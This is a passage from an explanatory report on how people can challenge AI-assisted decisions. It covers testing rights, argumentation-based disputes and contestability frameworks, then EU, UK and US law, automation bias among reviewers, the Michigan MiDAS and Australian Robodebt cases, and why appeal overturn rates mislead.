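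Stewart lists five ways a challenge can fail. The person may lack a stated reason for the decision, evidence to test that reason, someone to hear the challenge, a standard for judging it, or a remedy if it succeeds. A right to test provides only the evidence. In a survey of 168 legal cases, Stewart found that challengers with access to such evidence won far more often than those without it. Stewart attributes this largely to selection, because lawyers rarely bring cases they cannot prove, and challengers with strong cases may be more likely to obtain access.

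Critics worry that people will use the tests to learn which answers score well and change their applications to match. Huang and Grote add that this could increase inequality, because privileged people are better placed to do it. Stewart would limit each person to 50 queries, of which standard tests for protected characteristics would use 10 to 15, and would allow only licensed representatives to run the tests in sensitive areas such as fraud detection. Stewart also points out that testers have checked American landlords for discrimination since 1968 despite similar worries.

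But a query limit for each person does not stop people from pooling their results. A thousand refused applicants would have 50,000 queries between them. Pooling also weakens Stewart's answer about trade secrets, because someone with enough inputs and outputs can sometimes reconstruct a model without seeing inside it. A regulator could limit the total number of queries or add privacy protections, but either would leave some applicants with less evidence.

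Organisations can also cheat by making a system behave better when it detects a test. Stewart compares this to emissions fraud and proposes that regulators carry out unannounced audits, using test cases the organisation could not predict. A published commitment to the model would also help, because an auditor could check that the test copy matched the working system.

The burden on the challenger is harder to remove, because fifty queries are of little use to someone who does not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare this person to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows their own life but not which details matter. A doctor knows what to ask, and Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge could do the same for people contesting decisions. Stewart proposes automatic standard tests, reports in plain language and publicly funded testing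 services.

All of this costs money, though perhaps less than critics fear. Stewart cites about 8 million disputes a year among 200 million consumers under US credit-reporting law, a rate of 4%. A low rate keeps costs down, but it may also mean that many people with good cases never file a dispute.

### Attacking a premise

Formal argumentation is a branch of AI that represents an argument as a premise and a conclusion, and works out which conclusions still hold when arguments conflict. Dignum and colleagues use it to structure a challenge as a dialogue between the person affected and a representative of the organisation.

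In the care-home case, the council first claims, without giving a reason, that it should refuse the application. The man denies this, which amounts to asking why. The council gives the premise that he has less than 12 months' experience, and he disputes it. The council points to the 4 months in the file, and he produces one contract for 10 months and another for 4.

After each argument, one can recompute whether the refusal still follows. If the contracts outweigh the file, the premise fails and the refusal no longer follows. The council then needs a new argument, for example that the applicant spent the ten months in the laundry, which does not count as care work. If it has none, he wins. An organisation can still change its reasons in such a dialogue, but it has to do so openly and let the applicant reply.

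The main difficulty is deciding which arguments are stronger. Dignum and colleagues generally give most weight to arguments based on observed facts and least to unsupported claims, but let much of the ranking depend on context. For automated arbitration, the institution would also have to set a list of permitted arguments and evidence. The council could then exclude old contracts, or any argument about fairness. Dignum and colleagues suggest that people could contest the list too, but someone independent of the council would have to hear the challenge.

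Many models also lack premises of this kind. If a model combines hundreds of features into a score, council staff would have to add a premise such as "less than 12 months' experience" afterwards, and the applicant might refute that premise without challenging what produced the score. A prototype arbitrator exists, but Dignum and colleagues acknowledge that the approach still needs testing in practice.

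### Challenges to the design

All these methods begin after the council has refused someone. If care workers had tried the software before its launch, they might have noticed that it imported only one job.

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, use a broader definition of contestability that includes influence over future decisions. They propose a formula for it:

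contestability = α*E* + β*S* + γ*R*

*E* records whether people can act on the explanations they get, *S* whether they can get a decision or the system changed, and *R* is the success rate of the group whose challenges succeed least often. The Greek letters are weights. Including *R* is sensible, since an appeals process that only lawyers can use should not score highly. But success rates are a doubtful measure, because an organisation that decides well ought to win most appeals against its decisions. The condition for *S* is also weak, since the formal definition requires only one successful challenge for each stakeholder.

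Alfrink and colleagues, whose definition Huang and Grote consider too broad for their own purposes, offer a more practical framework. They assembled it from a small number of academic papers, many of which had not tested their proposals. It contains five features that a system should have:

- **Built-in safeguards** limit what the system can do alone. A second system outside the council could recheck refusals and send any disagreement to a person.
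- **Interactive control** lets people correct or override an output, so that the recruiter could add the missing job.
- **Explanations** cover the rules and the organisation as well as the calculation, and include a justification.
- **Human review and intervention requests** let the applicant put his case to someone who can change the result.
- **Tools for scrutiny**, such as technical documentation and performance figures, let outsiders examine the whole system.

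The framework adds six practices for the people who develop and run it:

- **Safeguards before development** include assessing possible harms and making contestability a condition for accepting the system.
- **Agonistic development** means inviting the people affected to argue about the design, for example about whether caring for a relative counts as experience.
- **Quality assurance during development** includes trials with users before launch, when developers can still fix the import cheaply.
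- **Quality assurance after deployment** treats appeals as information about the system. If ten applicants report missing jobs, the council should check everyone else's file.
- **Risk mitigation** includes teaching recruiters what the software can and cannot do.
- **Third-party oversight** gives trusted outsiders access to confidential models, which partly answers the objection about trade secrets.

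Even when people argue about the design early, the council has more power than they do, and can hold one meeting and then build what it had planned anyway. Many future applicants also don't yet know that the system will affect them. The literature behind the framework therefore suggests ongoing participation, with representatives whom the council might select much as courts select a jury.

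## Legal rights to an explanation and a challenge

The care-home applicant may know which job is missing from his file, but the council has to answer him only if a law requires it to. Several laws give people rights when a computer makes a significant decision about them, but fewer apply when the computer makes a recommendation and an official signs the decision, as in the housing refusal.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

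The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, so the difficult condition for the housing applicant is that the decision must rest solely on automated processing.

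In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". If officer 417 signs whatever the model recommends, the decision is still solely automated. The applicant would have to prove that, and one decision signed after four minutes is weak evidence. Figures showing that the officer followed the model every time for a year would be much stronger evidence, but she has no easy way to get them.

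The authorities also read Article 22 as a ban, which binds an organisation even if nobody complains. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A benefits agency will normally rely on a national law instead. That law must protect the person's interests, but the legislature chooses the safeguards. A bank's customer can therefore have a clearer right to contest under the GDPR than a benefit claimant, who depends on whatever appeal the benefit law provides.

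The Court of Justice of the European Union widened Article 22 in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a low score, and SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighed the data. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that otherwise the person could be left without an explanation from either company, because the lender would not know how the score was produced and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

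This reasoning helps the housing applicant because it depends on how much the score influenced the outcome. But SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, so if the housing agency runs its own model, a court might treat the score and the official's signature as one decision and ask only whether the review was meaningful. The Court also did not specify how much influence counts as "strongly".

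*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people in such cases to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the Court held means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A bare formula is not enough, because few people could understand it. The Court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, so it has the weaknesses Huang and Grote describe.

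A company that claims a trade secret must still give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

The GDPR guarantees information about a decision's logic only if Article 22 covers the decision, so a meaningful human review can remove that right too. People still have the general right to a copy of their personal data. The housing applicant could use it to obtain the 2,100 figure, which would help her more than an explanation of how the model works.

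### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It suspended the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently closed some whose ratings stayed low. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber had broken the ban in Article 22 and told drivers too little about the automated decisions.

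Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that these decisions should have been "looked at first by a human being" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). The timing matters because a driver who can appeal only after losing access to the app earns nothing from it in the meantime. On Verdier's account, the later appeal would not cure the breach.

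The case is less informative about how thorough human review must be, because the authority found no human review. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, proposes three tests: whether the reviewer can reach a different outcome and sometimes does, whether they see why the system flagged this particular person, and whether they have the time, training and standing to disagree. Officer 417 would probably fail the third test. The tests are sensible, but they come from a consultant, not the regulator.

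Uber has appealed. Hennis reports its reply that people take part in these decisions today and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

The penalty was about 46% of the legal maximum, by Rijo's calculation. A human rights group representing more than 170 drivers filed the complaint with France's data protection regulator in 2020, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The fine came six years later and does not compensate the drivers. A driver could hardly have brought the same case alone.

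### Article 86 of the AI Act

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can demand an explanation of a decision that an organisation based on a high-risk system's output, even if the decision was not solely automated. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting job applications, scoring credit and controlling access to some public services among the high-risk uses. The housing agency would still owe the applicant an explanation if officer 417 had studied the file for an hour.

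The organisation that uses the system has to provide the explanation. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for such organisations, the explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The housing agency would have to admit that a model recommended refusal, which it concealed in its letter. It is less certain whether the "main elements" include the single month behind the income figure. Article 86 gives the applicant no right to have anyone reconsider the refusal, so she would have to use the explanation in an appeal under another law.

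*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by moving the dates for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions the regulation did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026.

The right may still have little effect until December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act. An agency could plausibly argue that no system has that status yet. An applicant could just as plausibly reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that legislators could easily have delayed the right itself if they had wanted to.

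Article 111, reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, contains an exemption for systems already in use that could spare the housing agency from keeping logs until August 2030. The exemption covers the whole Act, which, read literally, includes Article 86. The agency might therefore not have to give explanations until then either, as long as it does not change the design of model 3.2.

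Even an agency that wants to explain a decision may be unable to, because it depends on its supplier's instructions for information about the system, and the supplier's duty to write them has been postponed. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system played a role in a decision about them has also been postponed. Few people are therefore likely to benefit much from Article 86 yet.

### The UK's Article 22C and the duty to inquire

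The UK replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions solely by automated means if they provide safeguards, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Under the new Article 22C, the person can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Human review keeps a decision outside the EU ban, but in the UK it can come after the decision, if the person asks for it.

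None of these safeguards covers a decision with meaningful human involvement. Huq argues that an older rule of public law can fill part of the gap. The rule comes from a dispute in the 1970s over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council dropped a plan to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives. This left it little time to select pupils for the grammar schools, and teachers threatened not to help with the selection. The education secretary judged the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

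The order failed in the courts. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run an adequate selection without them.

Huq applies the same duty to officials who rely on AI. If a system materially influences a decision, the official should inquire into both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How far the inquiry should go depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the output. The housing agency would need to know how model 3.2 performs on people with irregular pay. The Home Office should have questioned the voice-recognition results in the English-test case before anyone lost a visa.

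The obstacle is that courts rarely enforce the duty to investigate. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of Richard III, the High Court explained that the authority decides how much to investigate. A judge intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The decision stands even if further inquiries would have been sensible.

Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this is enough. He argues that the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where AI endangers fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing test can already achieve this, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more it needs to know about it, so an uninformed decision more readily counts as irrational.

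Huq and Craig would probably agree about an agency that asked nothing. If the housing agency had instead read the vendor's claim of 95% accuracy and checked nothing else, a judge applying the existing test might think this careless but not irrational, and uphold the refusal. Under more searching review, the judge could ask whether a general accuracy figure was good enough evidence for a decision about someone's home. Huq's position is easier for a court to adopt because it needs no new threshold, but Craig's would help more applicants in cases like this.

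Huq also cites *Balajigari* (2019), in which the Court of Appeal said that information matters more when an official has more discretion. An income limit leaves little discretion, so this part of the argument is least useful to people refused under fixed rules.

Whichever standard applies, the applicant can complain about a model only if they know it was used. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both Houses of Parliament, found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the law "patchy and confused" and warns that gaps in it leave some people without redress. The duty to inquire gives the applicant an argument to make in court, but no right to be told anything beforehand.

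### The United States

The US Constitution forbids government from taking away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a welfare agency to give notice of its reasons and hold a hearing before it stopped someone's payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court held that judges should decide what procedure is due in other cases by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

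AI mainly affects the risk of a mistake. If a model regularly misreads irregular pay, showing each claimant the income figure it used would prevent many errors at little cost, which is a strong argument for requiring this disclosure.

These rules apply only to government, whether a computer or an official makes the decision. Their protection is more certain for people who already receive a benefit than for those applying for one. The Supreme Court has not decided whether new applicants have a protected interest, though many lower courts have found one where the law entitles everyone who qualifies to the benefit. The housing applicant would have a stronger claim if the agency had stopped her payments instead of refusing to start them.

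Two older cases show how a human decision-maker can affect the way courts treat a secret algorithm. Houston's school district used a private company's secret algorithm to score teachers, and could dismiss those with low scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no way to check their scores, and the district later settled. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), by contrast, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a secret risk score when sentencing a man, partly because the score did not determine the sentence and the judge could depart from it. Due process still applied, but the judge's discretion made the secrecy easier to justify.

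In April 2025, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 set minimum practices for federal agencies' "high-impact" uses of AI, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies were to offer those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. A use can be high-impact even when an official makes the final decision, because the output can still be a principal basis for it. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive the practices for a particular use, and the memorandum does not by itself give refused applicants a right they can enforce in court.

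States have gone further. Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, was written to cover systems that are a "substantial factor" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing, not only fully automated ones. The state is now writing rules for a newer statute, the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act. A comment by Kerry Thornhill, published by Contestability, responds to the interim draft of 6 October 2026 and concerns people's rights to disclosure, correction and reconsideration.

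Thornhill separates correcting personal data from questioning what an organisation infers from it. The care-home applicant could use a right of correction to add his missing job. If the council had drawn an unsound inference from accurate data, he would have no error in the data to correct and would need reconsideration. Thornhill also asks for reviewers who can change the decision, protection from avoidable harm while the review is pending, and records of what the human decision-maker considered, made at the time. These are proposals, and the comment does not present them as existing Colorado law.

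### What a signature removes

| Right or duty | What triggers it | What the person can get | Effect of meaningful human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects | Depending on the exception, human intervention and a chance to contest | Removes it |
| AI Act Article 86 | A significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | An explanation from the organisation using the system | None |
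| UK Article 22C | A significant, solely automated decision | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | Removes it |
| UK duty to inquire | A public authority's decision made without the necessary information | A ground for judicial review | None |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | An AI output that is a principal basis for a high-impact decision by a federal agency | Human review and appeal, when appropriate | None |
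| US due process | Government takes away protected liberty or property | Notice and a hearing | May make courts less demanding |

In the EU and the UK, people can lose their clearest rights to contest an AI decision when an official signs off on it. The housing applicant might have had more rights if the agency had left the decision entirely to the AI. An agency that wants to avoid challenges therefore has a reason to add a reviewer who does just enough to count as human involvement. Regulators can treat a sham review as no review, but only if they find out that it was a sham.

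One argument for the distinction is that when an official really makes the decision, the person can already appeal and demand reasons, as with any official decision. Another is that extending special rights to every decision that involves software would cover trivial uses, such as a program that sorts applications by date. But ordinary appeals were designed for human reasoning, and an official who gives a reason for a refusal need not mention the model that suggested it.

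A legislature could define human involvement strictly, as in California's rules on automated decision-making technology, whose duties for businesses begin on 1 January 2027. Under those rules, a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A legislature could instead ask how much the output influenced the decision, as in SCHUFA, M-25-21 and Colorado's 2024 law. This test seems better suited to AI advice, because a bad score can mislead even a conscientious official. But influence is harder to prove than a signature, because it usually becomes visible only across many cases or in a record of what the official saw and did.

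### Detailed procedures and open standards

A right to contest also needs a procedure, and the GDPR sets few rules for one. Apart from a general one-month deadline for responding to requests, it leaves the organisation to decide who hears the challenge, what evidence the person sees and what counts as success.

American law on credit card bills is far more specific. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days, then correct the bill or explain why it won't within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days. Meanwhile, the customer can withhold the disputed amount, and the company may not report it as overdue. The Act also lists what counts as a billing error, so both sides know what can be disputed.

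A layperson can follow such a procedure without a lawyer, and a regulator can easily check whether a company met the deadlines. The protection during the dispute is especially valuable. For the housing applicant, the equivalent would be provisional payments until someone had looked at her other payslips. Such payments would cost the agency money whenever a refused applicant turned out to be ineligible.

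But a detailed procedure can still produce an unfair result. US copyright law lets a copyright holder have material removed from a website by sending a notice. The person who posted it can send a counter-notice, and the site then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright holder sues. The site can follow every step without anyone deciding who is right. Some people send false notices, and someone who posted lawful material may leave it offline rather than risk a lawsuit.

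Open-ended standards suit disputes that no fixed list of errors could cover. Under the EU's "right to be forgotten", for example, people can ask a search engine to remove links to outdated or irrelevant information about them. The company weighs each person's privacy against the public's interest in finding the information. The drawback is that a private company makes most of these judgments itself, out of public view.

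A mixture of fixed rules and open standards is probably best for AI recommendations. Rules can set deadlines, access to the recorded inputs and protection during the review in advance, because these are much the same in every case. Judging whether a score was a fair basis for refusing somebody needs a more open standard and a reviewer the decision-maker does not control.

### Why these rights seldom reach negotiations between states

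If the two provinces that share a river were independent states, the downstream one could use almost none of these laws to challenge the AI mediator's proposal of 55%. Data protection rights belong to living people, and Article 86 concerns harm to a person's health, safety or fundamental rights. A proposed treaty term also has no legal effect until both governments accept it, so there is no decision to contest yet.

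Exclusions remove many of the remaining rights. The GDPR does not cover what EU member states do under the common foreign and security policy, and the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. National courts are generally reluctant to review how their governments negotiate, and one state usually cannot sue another in its own courts over such matters. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented.

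Individuals may still have rights connected to a negotiation. A farmer whose personal data was entered into the AI mediator could ask for a copy where the GDPR applies, and could challenge a later decision that cut the farm's water allocation to carry out the treaty. The AI Act's high-risk list includes some systems used in alternative dispute resolution, so a person in an ordinary mediation might one day obtain an explanation under Article 86. Governments that want to inspect or challenge an AI mediator's proposals have to agree on those rights themselves, preferably before either sees a proposal it dislikes.

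## Who reviews the challenge and how often the outcome changes

Even if the law gives the housing applicant a right to appeal and she has the payslips to win, she still has to get through several stages before anyone changes the refusal. People with equally good cases drop out at each stage.

### From the letter to the correction

A person affected by a decision must first learn that the agency has made it and that she can object. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* describes a workshop of officials, technologists and lawyers who said that nobody can contest an automated decision without understandable notice. Some people never object because they have moved house or ignored a vague email. Others read the letter and assume the computer must be right.

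The person challenging the decision then has to file in time. Language models can help people draft appeals, but Boughey (2026) reports in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that these models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. People who file may therefore wait longer.

If the agency acts on its decision during that wait, some people will pay or give up before anyone hears their case. More than 23,000 workers in Michigan said that the state had demanded repayment of benefits before determining whether they had appealed. A court approved a $55 million settlement, as the state reported in *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025).

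Sometimes an agency agrees to pause debt collection but its software continues it. An Australian lawyer described a client with a brain injury who kept getting calls demanding repayment while her debt was under review. The agency first suggested that the calls were a scam, then admitted that its computer was making them and that nobody could override it, according to evidence quoted on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022).

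The reviewer also needs access to the record. In the legal cases Stewart surveyed, challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart attributes this gap largely to selection. All six cases against online platforms failed despite full access, because US law shields platforms from liability.

The reviewer has to be able to consider facts the software did not collect. If the law grants a benefit for "medical necessity", the Lawfare workshop would let applicants prove it with evidence outside the program's list of criteria. The outcome also depends on the reviewer's powers. A tribunal that decides the case afresh can grant the housing benefit itself, whereas a court that reviews only legality will often send the case back to the agency, which may run the same model again.

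Written reasons let the applicant see whether the reviewer looked at her payslips, and let other people rely on the ruling. The last stage is to correct similar cases. Abiri calls for remedies that fix both the outcome and the rule behind it. For the housing agency, this would mean searching its files for everyone it had refused because of one unusual month.

### Whether reviewers catch the computer's mistakes

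Reviewers are less likely to correct a mistake when doing so takes extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that showed this effect among 2,784 people working on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants with a favourable attitude to AI were also less likely to correct wrong suggestions.

An appeals office can create the same problem through the design of its form. If reviewers must write a paragraph to reverse a refusal but only tick a box to uphold it, a tired reviewer has a reason to uphold it. The office can remove this difference in effort by asking for reasons in both cases.

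Laboratory studies may exaggerate deference, though. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine studies used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their jobs, and studies that found some bias under similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. But an official with a long queue of appeals, expert or not, may gain by finishing quickly, much as online workers do.

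The experiment *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US public with a sample from the military academy at West Point. Participants first made an identification on their own, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their answer. The public switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the West Point sample in 3.9%. The experiment did not measure the opposite failure, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it.

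Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer is promising for appeals too. The reviewer would read the payslips and the benefit rules, record a provisional decision, and only then open the score. An auditor could later count how often the score changed the reviewer's mind, and in which direction. But everyone in the West Point experiment answered first, so its low rates do not show that answering first helps. The safety report also suggests giving users accurate expectations of how well a system performs. Here that would mean telling reviewers which cases it handles poorly, such as those with irregular pay.

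An agency cannot judge its reviewers by how often they agree with the AI. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 files, a reviewer who agrees with it 90 times may have caught all ten errors, or may have missed them all and reversed ten correct decisions. In an experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) uses the rate of agreement to measure automation bias, but it also measures accuracy, which distinguishes these two cases. An appeals office could measure accuracy by occasionally mixing in test files whose correct answer it already knows.

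### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to find and punish benefit fraud. MiDAS and its Australian counterpart, Robodebt, show how appeals work when software repeats one mistake thousands of times. They don't show how often a modern learning model is wrong, because both systems followed fixed rules that people had written.

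The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* (2020), described the process:

1. MiDAS compared benefit claims with the quarterly pay that employers reported. If an employer gave no weekly figures, it spread the total evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight would appear to have earned $500 a week throughout.
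2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who explained their claim with the option "I needed the money" had committed intentional fraud under its rules, even if they had also denied giving false information on purpose.
3. If the claimant did not reply within 10 or 14 days, it recorded fraud by default.
4. It demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. One woman faced a penalty of $28,380 on top of an alleged overpayment of $7,095.

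For each stage of every case, the agency's log listed the employee who had moved the case forward, or "batch" if the software had. The log could show that a person had handled the file, but not that the person had any evidence of intent. Even the human role was disputed. In one case, the log listed "batch" as closing the file about four hours after an employee had opened it, but an employee later swore that they had decided the case.

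Anyone accused could appeal to an administrative law judge within 30 days. A notice stated this on the back but did not mention that people could appeal late for good cause. The accusation of fraud came in a second notice with the same title, often under another case number, and it did not explain why the agency thought the false statement was deliberate. Claimants who had chosen paperless contact got only an email telling them to check their account. Some were careless, including one who admitted to regularly deleting the agency's emails, but many others learned of the debt after the deadline.

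Appeals resolved only a small share of the fraud cases. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved on appeal and 62,784 in which the person never appealed.

Those who did appeal joined a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Northern Express (2025) reported that one claimant fought for a year and a half and learned the details of the accusation only at the end. She had reported half of her fortnightly pay as her income for each week, while her employer had reported what she earned each week. Her win cleared her name but did not change the matching rule.

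An agency lawyer testified that they had recommended against the fraud rules, without result, according to the court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. A group of claimants sued in April 2015. The director switched off the automatic findings around August, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often.

### Australia's averaged incomes

Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in September 2016. It took the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office, divided it into equal fortnightly amounts, and compared these with what people had declared when they claimed benefits. A student who had earned everything over the summer could appear to have hidden income all year. Unless the student gave a satisfactory explanation, the government raised a debt against them.

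Robodebt's calculation left out the person's actual income in each fortnight, which the law required. The government's own lawyers had told the government this in December 2014, before the scheme started, as Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*.

Anyone with a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many who did were successful. Between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. In March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, held that the method was unlawful.

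The scheme survived because first-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. An appeal to the second tier would usually have made the result public, but the department did not appeal. In May 2018 an internal recommendation warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department also did not tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling in later cases, although its duties as a litigant required it to. It kept averaging and cited the tribunal members who had accepted the method as justification.

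*Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the ruling, and said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person. A simple count of the reasons for each loss would have revealed the pattern without the branch reading every decision.

In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. That was 32 months after Carney's ruling. By the newspaper's figures, the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

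Kyrou describes reforms that would have made this harder to hide. The tribunal's successor must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions, and its president must tell ministers about systemic errors. A senior panel can take a case that raises a wider issue and give a ruling that other members must consider. Kyrou believes these powers would have led the tribunal to address Robodebt by March 2017, but concedes that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle.

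### What an overturn rate hides

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 are wrong.

| | Wrong refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Appealed | 100 | 90 |
| Reversed | 80 | 0 |
| Still standing | 920 | 9,000 |

Reviewers reverse 80 of 190 appeals, an overturn rate of 42%. The agency's actual error rate is 10%, and appeals correct only 8% of its errors, leaving 920 people wrongly refused. A critic could quote the 42% as if it applied to every refusal, and the agency could reply that appeals overturn fewer than 1% of its refusals. Both figures are correct, but neither measures how many people are still wrongly refused.

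The rate can also fall when nothing has improved. If reviewers deferred to the software and reversed only 40 refusals, the rate would drop to 21% and 960 errors would remain uncorrected. If instead 400 more people with hopeless cases appealed, the rate would drop to 14%.

Michigan is unusual because the agency later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. Readers can compare its figures with those in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

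| Decisions counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings that people appealed | Judges upheld 8% | Open Minds |
| Appeals that did not involve fraud | Judges sided with the agency in 21% | FOX 17 |
| All agency decisions before judges in the year to September 2016 | Judges reversed or modified 41% | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |
| Some of the computer's fraud findings, in an early state review | 93% were wrong | Michigan Public |
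| 40,195 unappealed findings resolved by computer | Agency reversed 85% | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |
| 22,589 unappealed findings that also went to an investigator | Agency reversed 44% | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |

The last two rows total about 44,100 reversals, which is 70% of the unappealed findings and almost nine times the number of fraud cases that people had resolved through appeals.

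These percentages do not measure an AI model's error rate. In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not meant to commit fraud, so only the penalty was wrong. Examiners also overturned every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire, whatever the person had done. In its progress report *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency attributed 72% of reversals in cases with some staff involvement to the averaging of quarterly wages, which federal officials had since disallowed.

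The difference between 85% and 44% does not show how much the investigators helped. They may have caught some errors, but they also handled different cases, and staff who decided cases used the same decision rules as the software. Estimates of the extent of automation also vary. The agency attributed 64% of the unappealed cases to the computer, while the court cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of all the findings potentially came from "auto-adjudication", as the claimants' lawyers used the term.

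The same caution applies to health insurance appeals in the United States. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health cover for older Americans, patients contest only a small share of denials, and insurers reverse most of the contested ones. But an insurer may reverse a denial because a doctor sent a missing document, and the original decision may not have involved AI. The appeals also don't show how many of the uncontested denials were wrong.

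To estimate that number, an agency has to check some unappealed decisions. In the example of 10,000 refusals, 9,810 people did not appeal, and 900 of them had been wrongly refused. If careful reviewers checked 200 of these 9,810 files at random, they would expect to find about 18 errors, giving an estimated error rate of 9%, plus or minus four percentage points. A random sample like this is a better guide to the error rate among unappealed decisions than appeals are, however many people appeal.

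### Group challenges and outside audits

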